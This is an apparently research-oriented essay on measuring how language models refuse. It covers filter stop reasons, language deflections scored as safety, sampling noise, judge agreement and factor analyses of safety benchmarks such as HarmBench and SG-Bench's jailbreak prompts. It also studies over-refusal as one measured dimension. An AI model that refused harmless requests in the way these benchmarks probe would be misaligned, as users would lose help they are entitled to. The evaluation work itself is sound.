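According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a reply that the company's filter interrupts has its `stop_reason` field set to "refusal". A second field gives a category and an explanation. In the example on the 2025 version of the page, the reply contains the fragment "Hello.." and no refusal message. A judge that reads only the text could not tell that anything had been blocked, and might label the start of a harmful answer as partial compliance. The evaluation script would not report a problem either, because Anthropic's *Handling stop reasons* classes stop reasons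 as part of a successful response. The same guide describes the "refusal" value as Claude itself refusing, which blurs the distinction between model and filter.

Google's *Safety settings*, by contrast, says that a blocked request fails with an HTTP 400 error and a code such as "safety" or "jailbreak", and that the blocked content is never returned. An older format reported a blocked prompt in the field `promptFeedback.blockReason`, so a script written for one format may miss blocks in the other. The adjustable filters are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models, but Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* also describes a filter for prohibited content that customers can't configure. The entry for the catch-all code "OTHER" notes that the service does not support every language, so a block with that code may have nothing to do with harm.

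Similar filter blocks can appear in the data as a text fragment for Claude and a missing cell for Gemini. An evaluator who saves the status fields along with the text can code these blocks separately and run the analysis with and without them.

### Inability scored as safety

Many safety benchmarks count any reply without harmful content as safe, including replies from models that did not understand the request. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, investigated how common such replies are. They gave ten models harmful requests, each with a link to a web page that would help answer it. In one condition, the request was in English, the page was in Chinese, Hindi, Igbo or Swahili, and the model had to answer in the page's language.

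GPT-4o labelled the answers harmful or non-harmful. An automated audit then sorted a sample of the non-harmful ones into genuine refusals, *language deflections* (the model declined because of the language), failures to produce a usable answer, and answers that looked harmful. For the four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the audit covered 200 answers in Chinese and Hindi. Of these, 40.0 per cent were genuine refusals and 51.5 per cent were deflections or failures. The table compares these models with four larger commercial ones from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

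| Language of the answer | Small models: refusal | Small models: deflection or failure | Commercial models: refusal | Commercial models: deflection or failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 50.5% | 36.8% | 76.6% | 17.5% |
| Hindi | 30.5% | 64.7% | 77.9% | 14.8% |
| Igbo | 8.9% | 88.9% | 81.3% | 14.2% |
| Swahili | 25.0% | 71.6% | 90.9% | 6.1% |

Nawal and colleagues also translated the requests themselves into Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole. The small models' average rate of harmful answers was 52.7 per cent in these languages, down from 64.3 per cent in English. The estimated share of refusals stayed near 25 per cent, while failures rose from 8.2 to 22.0 per cent. On a harm benchmark, the result would still look like an improvement in safety. In a separate test, the small models could restate the goal of 99.2 per cent of the English requests, but only between 10.0 and 48.4 per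 cent in the other four languages.

No human checked the audit's labels, and one category is debatable. Some of the "failures" were generic answers with nothing actionable, which a model might give on purpose to avoid helping. If these don't count as failures, the figure falls from 51.5 per cent to 34.5 per cent. The problem also seems to be much smaller for stronger models. Zhang and colleagues ran a similar check on xAI's Grok models, the only family in their study that they suspected of misunderstanding prompts. They found that the models failed to understand the prompt in 2.2 per cent of cases.

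If the response matrix includes weak models, though, part of the apparent tendency to refuse may be poor comprehension of Hindi. Items in the same language could then correlate because the same models fail to understand them. Language deflections are abstentions and need a separate code from refusals of harmful requests. Unusable answers are not refusals of any kind.

### One sample or many

A language model usually picks each word partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal on one attempt and an answer on the next. A setting called *temperature* controls how random the choice is. Larsen sent 876 harmful prompts to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, 20 times each, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Depending on the model, 18 to 28 per cent of the prompts got responses with more than one of the three labels.

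Averaged over the models, 24.9 per cent of prompts flipped. If "partial" counts as refusing, the figure drops to 11.4 per cent, so for more than half of the prompts that flipped, the replies varied only between refusing and partly answering. If "partial" counts as complying, the figure is 17.8 per cent. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable. For 89 per cent of them, fewer than 16 of the 20 replies had the same label, whereas no self-harm prompt was that unstable.

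At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most probable word, so its replies should be identical. Even then, 5 to 12 per cent of prompts flipped, probably because of small rounding differences in the hardware. Inconsistent labelling by the judge also caused some of the flips. Qwen 2.5 gave exactly the same reply all five times to 154 prompts, but the judge gave mixed labels for nine of them.

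A rough calculation shows that sampling more replies makes the measured refusal rate more precise. If a model refuses a prompt with probability p, the refusal rate over n attempts has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.8, that is 0.40 for one attempt and 0.13 for ten. For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen found that a single reply matched the majority of all 20 replies on 92.5 per cent of prompts, and the majority of ten replies matched it on 97.8 per cent.

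An error rate of 7.5 per cent often matters little for a model's average score, since random errors on different prompts tend to cancel. It matters more for counting dimensions, because noise in individual cells weakens the correlations between items. To show this, Zhang and colleagues simulated models that differed on exactly one dimension, then applied *principal component analysis*, which finds the axis along which the models differ most and calculates its share of the total variance. The first component accounted for 24 per cent of the variance with one sample per prompt, 73 per cent with ten samples, and more than 85 per cent with thirty.

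A researcher who saw the 24 per cent might well conclude that refusal was not one trait, even though in this simulation it was. The percentages depend on how close the simulated refusal rates are to 0 or 1, so a real dataset with ten samples could be one-dimensional without reaching 73 per cent. Zhang and colleagues settled on ten samples for their own study to limit the cost, and still had to collect 1.9 million replies.

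More samples only remove errors that vary from one attempt to the next. If a judge misreads one model's style of refusing, it will make the same mistake on all ten replies. Averaging the samples suits a study of traits, but someone worried about attackers may prefer to fail a model if it complies even once, because an attacker can try again. Among the prompts where Larsen saw at least one full compliance, the median number of attempts needed to get one was about two.

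### Checks before a factor analysis

**Human agreement.** People should label a sample of replies from every model and language in the matrix, because an overall figure can hide a weak spot. In Zhang and colleagues' validation, one evaluator's agreement with the judge ranged from 0.56 for Chinese to 1.00 for Arabic, Korean and Swahili, though with only 30 replies per language. These figures are *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for agreement by chance:

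κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The correction for chance agreement matters when nearly all replies get the same label. Larsen's two judges agreed on 89.1 per cent of replies, but since both called most replies refusals, they would have agreed on about 71.2 per cent by chance. That gives κ = (0.891 − 0.712) / (1 − 0.712) = 0.62. In a more extreme case from Zhou and colleagues, two judges agreed 99.2 per cent of the time about whether GPT-5.4-mini had given harmful help, but κ was 0.08 because one judge flagged 5 replies and the other 19, with only one in common.

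Raters tend to agree more about refusal than about harm. In *Blind Refusal* (2026), a study of requests to get around unjust rules, the judge's kappa with two reviewers was 0.89 and 0.93 for whether the model helped, deflected or refused. For harm it was 0.56 and 0.50, because the judge reported harm more often than the reviewers did.

A judge's strictness distorts the correlations between items mainly when it differs from model to model. When Zhang and colleagues replaced GPT-5.2 with Claude 4.5 Sonnet as the judge, the rate of unsafe replies rose from 6.6 to 9.7 per cent for GPT-4o-mini but only from 2.8 to 3.6 per cent for DeepSeek's model. If scoring the replies again with a second judge changes the number of factors or the models' positions on them, the analysis is partly measuring the judge.

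Declining is a pass on a harmful prompt and a failure on a harmless one. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) presents a benchmark of coding requests that nobody could fulfil, where declining is the right answer. It also includes solvable tasks as controls, so the same reply can be right on one item and wrong on another. Its judge found every reply that people had labelled a refusal, but detecting a refusal doesn't establish whether it was correct. If one dataset codes 1 as "refused" and another codes 1 as "passed", merging them can turn a correlation of 0.6 into −0.6. It is safest to store whether the model declined and work out passes and failures afterwards.

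Studies also need a rule for empty or incomplete replies. Nawal and colleagues scored valid empty replies as non-harmful, while Zhou and colleagues treated them as missing. With a limit of 1,024 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), one of Zhou and colleagues' models was cut off in 10.0 per cent of its replies. Raising the limit to 4,096 reduced this to 0.8 per cent for Gemini.

Zhang and colleagues treated the 0.7 per cent of their replies that were invalid or missing as "missing at random", meaning that the gaps do not depend on what the missing scores would have been. With so few gaps, the assumption is fairly harmless. It is much less plausible when the gaps come from a filter or from a judge that declines to score harmful material, because the most dangerous prompts are then the most likely to go missing. When Zhou and colleagues used an LLM judge to screen their translated prompts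 before the experiment, 14 of the 17 harmful requests about chemical or biological topics that reached the screening dropped out, with 105 missing verdicts between them. A table of missing scores by model and harm category would show such a pattern before the factor analysis begins.

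## Counting the dimensions behind several benchmarks

After scoring every reply on several benchmarks, an evaluator can estimate how many latent dimensions underlie the scores. The evaluator usually estimates each model's position on each benchmark, correlates the positions, extracts factors from the correlations, rotates the factors and decides how many to keep.

### Four invented scales

Suppose a large group of models takes four tests, each recording how often a model declines. Two contain harmful requests, one about phishing and the other about weapons. The other two contain questions no model could answer properly, because they ask for private facts or leave out a necessary detail.

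The analyst first fits the two-parameter IRT model to each test separately, which gives every model one position θ per test. Percentages would do nearly as well here. The advantages of θ are that items which separate the models sharply count for more, and that positions stay comparable when a model has a few replies missing. Suppose the positions correlate like this:

| | Phishing | Weapons | Private facts | Missing details |
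|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Weapons | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Private facts | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Missing details | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

To extract factors, the analyst looks for a few axes that capture most of the variation. Each scale has a variance of 1 after standardising, so the total is 4. An axis is a weighted sum of the scales, with weights whose squares add up to 1. The largest variance that any such sum can reach is the table's first *eigenvalue*. Here the best choice is a weight of ½ on every scale, which gives

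(4 × 1 + 4 × 0.8 + 8 × 0.1) / 4 = 2.0

The second eigenvalue is the largest variance among sums that are uncorrelated with the first sum. Weights of ½ on the harm scales and −½ on the knowledge scales give (4 + 3.2 − 0.8) / 4 = 1.6. The last two eigenvalues, 0.2 each, come from the small differences between the two scales in each pair. The first axis therefore accounts for half the variance, and the first two together account for 90 per cent.

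A single "tendency to decline" accounts for half the variance, but one factor can't produce this table. Under a one-factor model, the correlation between two scales is the product of their loadings. Multiplying the phishing–weapons correlation by the private facts–missing details correlation should therefore give the product of all four loadings. Multiplying the phishing–private facts correlation by the weapons–missing details correlation should give the same number, but the two results are 0.64 and 0.01.

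Eigenvalues of the full table include noise specific to each scale. *Minimum-residual factor analysis* excludes that noise by finding loadings that reproduce only the correlations between scales. Two factors reproduce these correlations exactly and account for 80 per cent of the variance instead of 90.

Before rotation, every scale loads 0.67 on the first factor. On the second, the harm scales load 0.59 and the knowledge scales load −0.59. An analyst could describe this as a general tendency to decline plus a contrast between harm and ignorance. *Rotation* turns the axes to make the loadings easier to read. After an *oblique* rotation, which allows the factors to correlate, each scale loads 0.89 on the factor for its own pair and zero on the other, and the factors correlate at 0.125. This looks like two nearly unrelated traits. Both sets of loadings fit the data equally well, so the analyst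 needs some other reason to choose between the two descriptions.

The last decision is how many factors to keep. Even when scales are unrelated, chance correlations push the largest eigenvalue above 1. *Parallel analysis* generates many random datasets with the same number of models and scales. It keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue exceeds the eigenvalue of the same rank in a set share of the random datasets, usually 95 per cent. With a reasonable number of models, it would keep two factors in the invented example.

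### Eight safety benchmarks

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) applied this procedure to eight benchmarks. They used OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, to collect one reply per prompt from up to 192 models at temperature zero. They then dropped items that had no valid scores or on which every model scored the same, which left 5,067 of the 5,255 items.

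| Benchmark | What it tests | Scoring | Items | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | LLM judge | 296 | Refusal strictness |
| SORRY-Bench | Refusing harmful requests | Fine-tuned LLM | 438 | Refusal strictness |
| AHB | Refusing harmful requests | LLM judge | 676 | Refusal strictness |
| OR-Bench-Hard | Answering harmless requests that look harmful | LLM judge | 1,318 | Refusal strictness, reversed |
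| Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | Classifier | 802 | Truthfulness |
| TruthfulQA | Answering truthfully | Similarity to reference answers | 817 | Truthfulness |
| AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | Phrase search | 520 | Contextual harm |
| Health-ORSC | Contextual harm in health | Phrase search | 200 | Contextual harm |

The Adversarial Humanities Benchmark (AHB) tests whether models still behave safely when the style of a request changes. OR-Bench-Hard is the difficult subset of *OR-Bench* (2024), a collection of 80,000 harmless prompts for measuring over-refusal.

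When IRT is fitted to so few models, an item may happen to divide them perfectly, which makes its best-fitting discrimination infinite. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues therefore added priors, assumptions that pull extreme estimates towards ordinary values. To check the effect, they split the models into halves, picked the 25 most discriminating HarmBench items in one half and re-estimated those items' discrimination in the other. The items kept 38 per cent of their apparent discrimination without priors and 76 per cent with them.

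The factor analysis used 134 models. It excluded another 35 that had replied on all eight benchmarks, because a judge had failed to score at least one of their replies. If judges tend to fail on a certain style of reply, this strict rule removes models with that style.

One factor explained 47 per cent of the variance in the models' positions, two explained 69 per cent and three 77 per cent. These percentages describe the eight estimated positions per model, so they don't mean that three factors predict 77 per cent of individual replies. For comparison, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes Ilić and Gignac's analysis of capability benchmarks, in which a single general factor explained 65.6 per cent of the variance.

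Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used two measures of fit alongside parallel analysis. The *root mean square error of approximation* (RMSEA) measures how far the correlations implied by the factors are from the observed ones, allowing for sampling error and the number of loadings. By convention, a value below 0.06 is a close fit. The one-factor model had an RMSEA of 0.32, which is very poor. The *comparative fit index* (CFI) compares a model with a baseline in which the benchmarks are unrelated. A CFI of 0.95, the usual minimum, means that the factors remove 95 per cent of the baseline's misfit. The CFI was 0.88 with two factors and 0.97 with three.

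The criteria don't all support three factors. Parallel analysis kept three when it used the minimum-residual method but two when it used principal components. The RMSEA improved with each added factor but never reached a close fit. The CFI of 0.97 is weaker evidence of a good fit than it seems, because the three-factor model has the equivalent of 21 free loadings to fit only 28 correlations among the eight benchmarks.

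The refusal strictness factor has the firmest support. Models' positions on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89, and both correlate negatively with OR-Bench-Hard (−0.67 to −0.77) because it rewards answering. Truthfulness is almost unrelated to strictness, with a correlation of 0.01, while contextual harm correlates with strictness at 0.65.

### The check on individual items

The two-stage method assumes that each item depends only on the dimension for its own benchmark. If some HarmBench items also depended on truthfulness, a model's position on the HarmBench dimension would partly reflect its truthfulness. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested the assumption by fitting multidimensional IRT models, which let every item depend on every dimension, directly to the 5,055 items that still varied among the 134 language models.

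They compared the fits by *held-out likelihood*, estimating the item parameters from four-fifths of the models and then calculating how probable the fitted equations made the replies of the remaining fifth. An extra dimension that captures only noise should not improve predictions for the held-out models. The *Bayesian information criterion* (BIC) uses the same data for fitting and evaluation but adds a penalty for each parameter, and lower values are better. The average probability in the table is calculated from the held-out likelihood and is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the fitted equations assigned to the held-out models' actual replies.

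| Dimensions | Held-out log-likelihood | Gain | Average probability | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −281,521 | | 66.0% | 582,104 |
| 2 | −266,803 | 14,718 | 67.4% | 570,869 |
| 3 | −260,009 | 6,794 | 68.1% | 573,025 |
| 4 | −257,724 | 2,286 | 68.4% | 582,976 |

BIC is best with two dimensions. Each further dimension adds about 5,000 parameters, roughly one per item, and the third doesn't improve the fit enough to offset the added penalty. Held-out likelihood keeps improving up to four dimensions, but the gains shrink quickly after three. A single dimension is clearly inadequate by both criteria. A version of parallel analysis on the items gave an upper limit of 22 components, but this mostly reflects how poorly that method works when items far outnumber models.

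The improvements in average probability are small in absolute terms. Much of what determines a reply is specific to the item or due to chance, so a second dimension can be real and still do little to help predict a particular reply.

### Doubts about the three factors

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues consider only "at least two" dimensions to be robust. In a post that accompanies their paper and shares its title, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, they describe the dimensions' names as summaries of loading patterns that they "eyeballed carefully" and that need more validation.

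The truthfulness and contextual harm factors rest on only two benchmarks each, so each factor does little more than restate one correlation. AdvBench and Health-ORSC correlate at 0.58, which a factor could reproduce with loadings of 0.76 and 0.76, or 0.95 and 0.61. Correlations with the other six benchmarks narrow the range of possible loadings, but a third benchmark of the same kind would be a much better test of whether the factor exists outside this pair.

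The benchmarks also fit their factors less neatly than the names suggest. AHB belongs to refusal strictness and TruthfulQA to truthfulness, and these factors are almost uncorrelated. But the two benchmarks correlate at −0.56, so at least one of them must depend on something besides its own factor.

The pairing of Do-Not-Answer with TruthfulQA rather than HarmBench is also odd. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) collected 939 questions for *Do-Not-Answer* that a responsible model should not simply answer, many of them fairly mild. They sorted replies into six categories and treated five as generally harmless. One is disagreeing with the question, such as answering "No" to "Are all skinny girls just vain?". Another is admitting ignorance or inability. When asked for information about a person or an organisation, models often replied that they had no access to it.

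*TruthfulQA* (2021), which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, also counts abstentions as truthful, so a model that answered "No comment" to every question would be perfectly truthful by its definition. A model that corrects false assumptions and readily admits ignorance could therefore do well on both benchmarks without being strict about harm, and the "truthfulness" factor may partly be a tendency to abstain. However, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues scored TruthfulQA with BLEURT-20, a program that measures how closely a reply resembles reference answers, so an abstention would pass only if it was worded like an accepted answer.

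That method of scoring is unstable. When the researchers collected replies from the same services again, the median service got a different score on 25 per cent of TruthfulQA items, compared with 2.8 per cent of Do-Not-Answer items. Averaging over 817 items removes much of this noise, but the correlation between the two benchmarks could still change with a better scorer.

A more serious problem is that the scoring methods divide the benchmarks into the same groups as the factors do. All four strictness benchmarks use a language model as the judge, the two contextual-harm benchmarks use a phrase search, and the truthfulness pair uses neither. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) notes that factor analysis can reveal formatting artefacts instead of the intended capability. Psychologists use the term *method effect* for a correlation that arises because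 two tests share a format or a scorer.

AdvBench's place in the contextual harm factor is the most doubtful. It consists of openly harmful requests, much like HarmBench's, and has little to do with context or health. Because phrase searches miss many indirect refusals, AdvBench and Health-ORSC could correlate partly because of how models word their refusals. The correlation of 0.65 between contextual harm and strictness is about what one might expect if they were the same trait measured with different scorers. The researchers could test this with little extra work by using HarmBench's judge to score the existing AdvBench replies. If AdvBench then joined the strictness factor, the contextual harm factor would be largely a result of the scoring method.

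Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also did not specify which set of Health-ORSC prompts their 200 items came from. In *Health-ORSC-Bench*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) rewrote 2,306 harmful prompts to produce 31,920 harmless health prompts that sound dangerous. The meaning of the factor depends on which set was used, because models should refuse the harmful prompts but not the harmless ones. Shared prompts probably don't explain the link with AdvBench, because only about 88 of the harmful prompts came from it.

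Finally, the 134 models are not independent. Alibaba made 36 of the original 192, and the list includes successive snapshots of the same product, as well as models from Nous Research and NVIDIA that are further-trained versions of Meta's Llama. It also includes Llama Guard 4, a classifier for flagging unsafe messages that was never meant as a chatbot. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, call dependence between related models *pseudo-replication* and warn that it makes estimates look too precise and biases the factor structure towards the largest families. This makes parallel analysis with 134 random cases too lenient. If the models carry as much information as 50 unrelated ones, the random datasets should have 50 rows, which would raise the threshold for the third factor. Leaving out one developer at a time would show whether the factors depend on a single family.

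None of these objections shows that a single dimension is enough. Models do seem to rank differently on HarmBench than on TruthfulQA, and the item-level check strongly supports a second dimension. But the evidence that contextual harm is a separate trait is much weaker.

### Reasons the suite leaves out

Factor analysis can only find differences that the chosen benchmarks bring out. For example, *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the non-profit research institute Ai2, applied multidimensional IRT to 100 open-weight models on 16 benchmarks, six of reasoning and ten of safety. It found two dimensions, which Ai2 identified as general reasoning and safety, and found the same two when the analysis was repeated. HarmBench correlated with the safety dimension at 0.90, ignoring the arbitrary sign of the axis. BBQ, a test of social bias that evaluators often group with safety benchmarks, correlated with general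 reasoning instead, at 0.85.

In that collection, the differences between kinds of safety benchmark were small compared with the difference between safety and reasoning. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues included no reasoning benchmarks in their suite, which lets the finer differences show up but makes it hard to tell whether one of their factors is partly general ability. Ai2 states that a different set of benchmarks could produce different dimensions.

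The same limit applies to the reasons for refusing. The table shows how far the eight benchmarks cover each one.

| Reason for refusing | Coverage in the eight benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Harm | Extensive: most of the suite, with OR-Bench-Hard testing harmless lookalikes |
| Missing knowledge | Incidental: Do-Not-Answer and TruthfulQA can reward abstention, but neither isolates it |
| Operator policy | None |
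| Persona | None |

No analysis of this suite could find a dimension for operator policy or persona. The suite also has no scale on which models should decline when a fact is missing rather than invent one. The three factors describe how models differ on requests that are harmful, look harmful or invite a false answer, so we can infer little from them about whether refusal as a whole is one trait.

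### A battery for all four reasons

A better test, such as the one below, would have at least three scales for each reason, so that no factor is inferred from a single correlation.

| Reason | Three scales | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Phishing, weapons, harassment | The same topic with a harmless purpose |
| Missing knowledge | Private facts, questions nobody can answer, missing details | A similar question with the necessary facts supplied |
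| Operator policy | Banned topics, banned actions, banned formats | The same request without the ban |
| Persona | A medieval monk, a toddler, a person who speaks only French | The same request with a neutral role |

The requests in the policy and persona rows should be harmless, so that harm can't be the reason for declining. Every scale should use the same coding to record whether the model declined. The controls need their own scales. If a supposed refusal trait also predicts declining on the controls, it may be a general reluctance to do tasks or an inability to understand them.

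The natural analysis is a *bifactor model*, which has one general factor and a specific factor for each group of items. For a single item, the probability that a model declines is

P = σ(a₀g + a₁s − b)

where g is the model's general tendency to decline, s is its additional tendency to decline for the reason that the item tests, a₀ and a₁ are the item's discriminations on each, and b lowers the probability for items that models seldom decline. In the standard version, the general and specific factors are all uncorrelated with one another, so whatever the four reasons have in common must go into g.

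In the invented example from the start of the section, scales for different reasons correlate at 0.1. Only the general factor can produce that correlation, so each scale's general loading is √0.1 = 0.32. Scales within a pair correlate at 0.8, and the specific factors account for the remaining 0.7, which gives loadings of √0.7 = 0.84. The general factor then explains 10 per cent of each scale's variance and the specific factor 70 per cent, so calling refusal one trait would be misleading. If the correlations across reasons were 0.6 instead, the shares would be 60 and 20 per cent, and a single refusal score would make much more sense.

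Four reasons for declining are enough to test for a general factor, whereas almost any positive correlations among two or three would fit one. If there is a general factor, the earlier multiplication check should hold, so the harm–knowledge correlation times the policy–persona correlation should equal the harm–policy correlation times the knowledge–persona correlation. If harm correlates strongly with policy, and knowledge with persona, but the two pairs are unrelated, the check fails and there is no general tendency to decline.

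There is some reason to expect refusal to combine a general trait with more specific ones. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compared models' internal activity on matched sets of prompts and concluded that the two kinds of refusal share a commitment to decline, which then takes a form specific to each kind. A bifactor model similarly uses a general factor and specific factors to describe differences between models. But a shared mechanism inside each model doesn't guarantee that the rates of the two kinds of refusal correlate across models.

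Hardy and colleagues compared the bifactor model with five alternatives on capability benchmarks. They used replies from more than 4,000 language models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models on six benchmarks. They measured prediction by mean absolute error and by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen pass gets a higher predicted value than a randomly chosen failure.

| Structure | RMSEA | Held-out AUC | Held-out error |
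|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated factor for each benchmark | 0.09 | 0.95 | 0.22 |
| One general factor | 0.06 | 0.90 | 0.23 |
| General factor acting through benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Correlated benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.35 |
| Bifactor | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.21 |
| Bifactor with correlated specific factors | 0.04 | 0.77 | 0.32 |

The most flexible structure had the best RMSEA but predicted held-out replies badly, as overfitted models do. Hardy and colleagues preferred the plain bifactor model as a compromise between fit, prediction and simplicity. They also found that flexible structures could fit well even with items shuffled randomly between benchmarks. An analysis of refusals should include the same control, with items shuffled between reasons for refusal. If the shuffled items fit as well as the correctly grouped ones, the specific factors aren't measuring those reasons.

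In the eight-benchmark study, using different scorers for different benchmarks could create separate factors. The twelve-scale battery would have a different problem if one judge scored every scale, because that judge's errors about a model's style would affect all the scores and could look like a general tendency to refuse. Scoring every reply with two independent methods would let the analyst estimate the method effects separately.

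The number of models is still the hardest constraint. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, simulated benchmark data under 18,000 conditions. They found that classical estimation methods could become infeasible on large benchmarks, and that the faster alternatives gave unreliable rankings and item estimates when there were few models or the models' abilities were far from normally distributed. Before collecting any replies, the designers of the battery could simulate as many unrelated model families as they expect to find, give them known general and specific tendencies, and check whether the analysis recovers those tendencies. If it can't, fewer and longer scales would be safer than a more elaborate statistical model.

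## Whether benchmarks called "refusal" agree with one another

In the eight-benchmark study by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, AdvBench fell on a different factor from HarmBench, and either the prompts or the scorer could be the cause. In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed separating such explanations by measuring each of several traits by several methods.

### Traits and methods

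A test has *convergent validity* if its scores agree with those of other tests of the same trait, and *discriminant validity* if they agree less with those of tests of different traits. Campbell and Fiske's *multitrait-multimethod matrix* shows both. The table is an invented example with two traits, harmful refusal and abstention, each measured by two tests. In one test an LLM judge scores free replies, and the other is multiple choice.

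| | Harm, judged | Abstention, judged | Harm, multiple choice | Abstention, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm, judged | (0.9) | | | |
| Abstention, judged | 0.3 | (0.9) | | |
| Harm, multiple choice | 0.7 | 0.1 | (0.9) | |
| Abstention, multiple choice | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | (0.9) |

The figures in brackets are *reliabilities*, the correlation of each test with a repeat of itself. The two tests of harmful refusal correlate at 0.7 although their methods differ, which is good evidence that they measure the same thing. Harmful refusal and abstention correlate at 0.1 when the methods differ and 0.3 when they match, so sharing a method adds about 0.2. If instead tests of the same trait by different methods correlated at 0.3, and tests of different traits by the same method at 0.7, a model's rank would depend more on the test's format than on the trait the test is named after.

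Measurement noise also lowers the correlation between benchmarks. If two benchmarks each have a reliability of 0.9, an observed correlation of 0.7 implies a correlation of 0.7 / √(0.9 × 0.9) = 0.78 between the underlying traits. With reliabilities of 0.5, the observed correlation for the same two traits would be only 0.39.

### Ten benchmarks with one label

Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 published benchmarks, 17 of capability and 39 of safety. They compared groups of benchmarks because published benchmarks don't cover every combination of trait and method. To form the groups, they took a short phrase from each benchmark's paper describing what the benchmark measured, then gave benchmarks with similar aims the same "assigned concept". They used HELM's categories where those existed. This produced four capability concepts, such as reasoning and knowledge, and seven safety concepts,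 including refusal.

The refusal label covers benchmarks with rather different aims. The SORRY-Bench paper describes an evaluation of "safety refusal", the HarmBench paper describes a framework for automated red teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), and the SG-Bench paper covers whether safety carries over to new tasks and kinds of prompt. The group also includes the unsafe prompts from three over-refusal benchmarks. Desai and colleagues excluded eight benchmarks, either because the best models scored too close together or because formatting problems had scrambled the rankings. None was a refusal benchmark, so ten remained in that group.

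They then calculated *Spearman's correlation* between the model rankings on each pair of benchmarks. The correlation is 1 if two benchmarks put the models in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. Capability benchmarks with the same label agreed consistently, but correlations among the refusal benchmarks varied widely and were often close to zero or negative. Noise in individual replies probably isn't the main reason for the disagreement, because most benchmarks contributed hundreds of items, up to a limit of 1,000.

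Averaged over concepts, the correlation between benchmarks with the same safety label was 0.29 lower than between benchmarks with the same capability label. The gap was 0.21 for models released before October 2024 and 0.38 for later ones, so older, weaker models do not explain the disagreement.

The researchers also compared replies to individual items, using the 37 benchmarks with pass/fail scores. For each pair of benchmarks, A and B, they fitted the Rasch model in two ways. One version gives each model a single position θ for both benchmarks:

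P = σ(θ − b)

The other gives it a separate position on each:

P = σ(θ_A − b) for items in A, and P = σ(θ_B − b) for items in B

They held out a fifth of the scores, predicted them with each version and compared the AUCs. If both benchmarks measure the same trait, using separate positions should barely raise the AUC.

| Benchmarks compared | Mean AUC gain from separate traits |
|---|---|
| Knowledge with knowledge | 0.002 |
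| Same capability concept, all concepts | 0.012 |
| Reasoning with reasoning | 0.016 |
| Refusal with refusal | 0.021 |
| Same safety concept, all concepts | 0.032 |

A gain of 0.032 means that using separate traits puts about three more of every 100 pass–failure pairs in the right order. The gain for refusal is closer to the gain for reasoning than to the safety average, so refusal seems to be one of the more coherent safety labels.

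These gains are small partly because both versions include item difficulty. Knowing which prompts nearly every model refuses is enough to order many of the pairs, without any information about how the models differ. Two benchmarks can therefore rank the models quite differently and still produce only a modest gain. A gain can also appear when the benchmarks share a trait, because the Rasch model can't allow for one benchmark separating the models more sharply than the other.

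### Multiple choice and free replies

Two of the ten refusal benchmarks are versions of SG-Bench. In one, the model writes free replies to *jailbreaks* (prompts designed to bypass its safety training) and an LLM judge scores them. In the other, the model may answer only "Option A" or "Option B". Desai and colleagues applied *hierarchical clustering*, which repeatedly merges the most similar groups, to all the benchmarks of refusal, reasoning and comprehension. The multiple-choice version of SG-Bench grouped with the other multiple-choice tests rather than with the refusal benchmarks scored by a judge.

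This benchmark's rankings correlate at about 0.5 with those of two reasoning tests, one of them taken from the American law school admission exam. Treating the benchmark and each reasoning test as measuring separate traits still improved item-level predictions by 0.030 and 0.035, more than for a typical pair of refusal benchmarks, so the correlations do not establish that it is a reasoning test. But a model can get full marks on it without declining a request in its own words. Nine of the 45 pairs of refusal benchmarks include this one, so it may account for some of the low correlations.

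To measure the effect of format more generally, Desai and colleagues treated every pair of these benchmarks as one data point in a regression, which can be written as

r = β₀ + β₁ × (same concept) + β₂ × (same format)

r is the correlation between the two rankings, and each bracket is 1 if the benchmarks share that property and 0 if they don't. HarmBench appears in many of the pairs, so the pairs are not independent and ordinary tests would overstate significance. The *partial Mantel test* accounts for this by shuffling the benchmarks many times and counting how often coefficients this large appear by chance.

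With three formats (multiple choice, free replies that must match a reference answer, and free replies with an LLM judge), sharing a format predicted agreement between benchmarks about twice as strongly as sharing a concept. The coefficients were 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept, both statistically significant.

The researchers then reduced format to whether an LLM judge did the scoring. The coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the one for concept fell to −0.058. This is probably because the two properties almost coincide, not because the refusal label is meaningless once we know how a benchmark is scored. LLM judges scored nine of the ten refusal benchmarks and none of the reasoning or comprehension benchmarks, so any two judge-scored benchmarks in this analysis were both about refusal.

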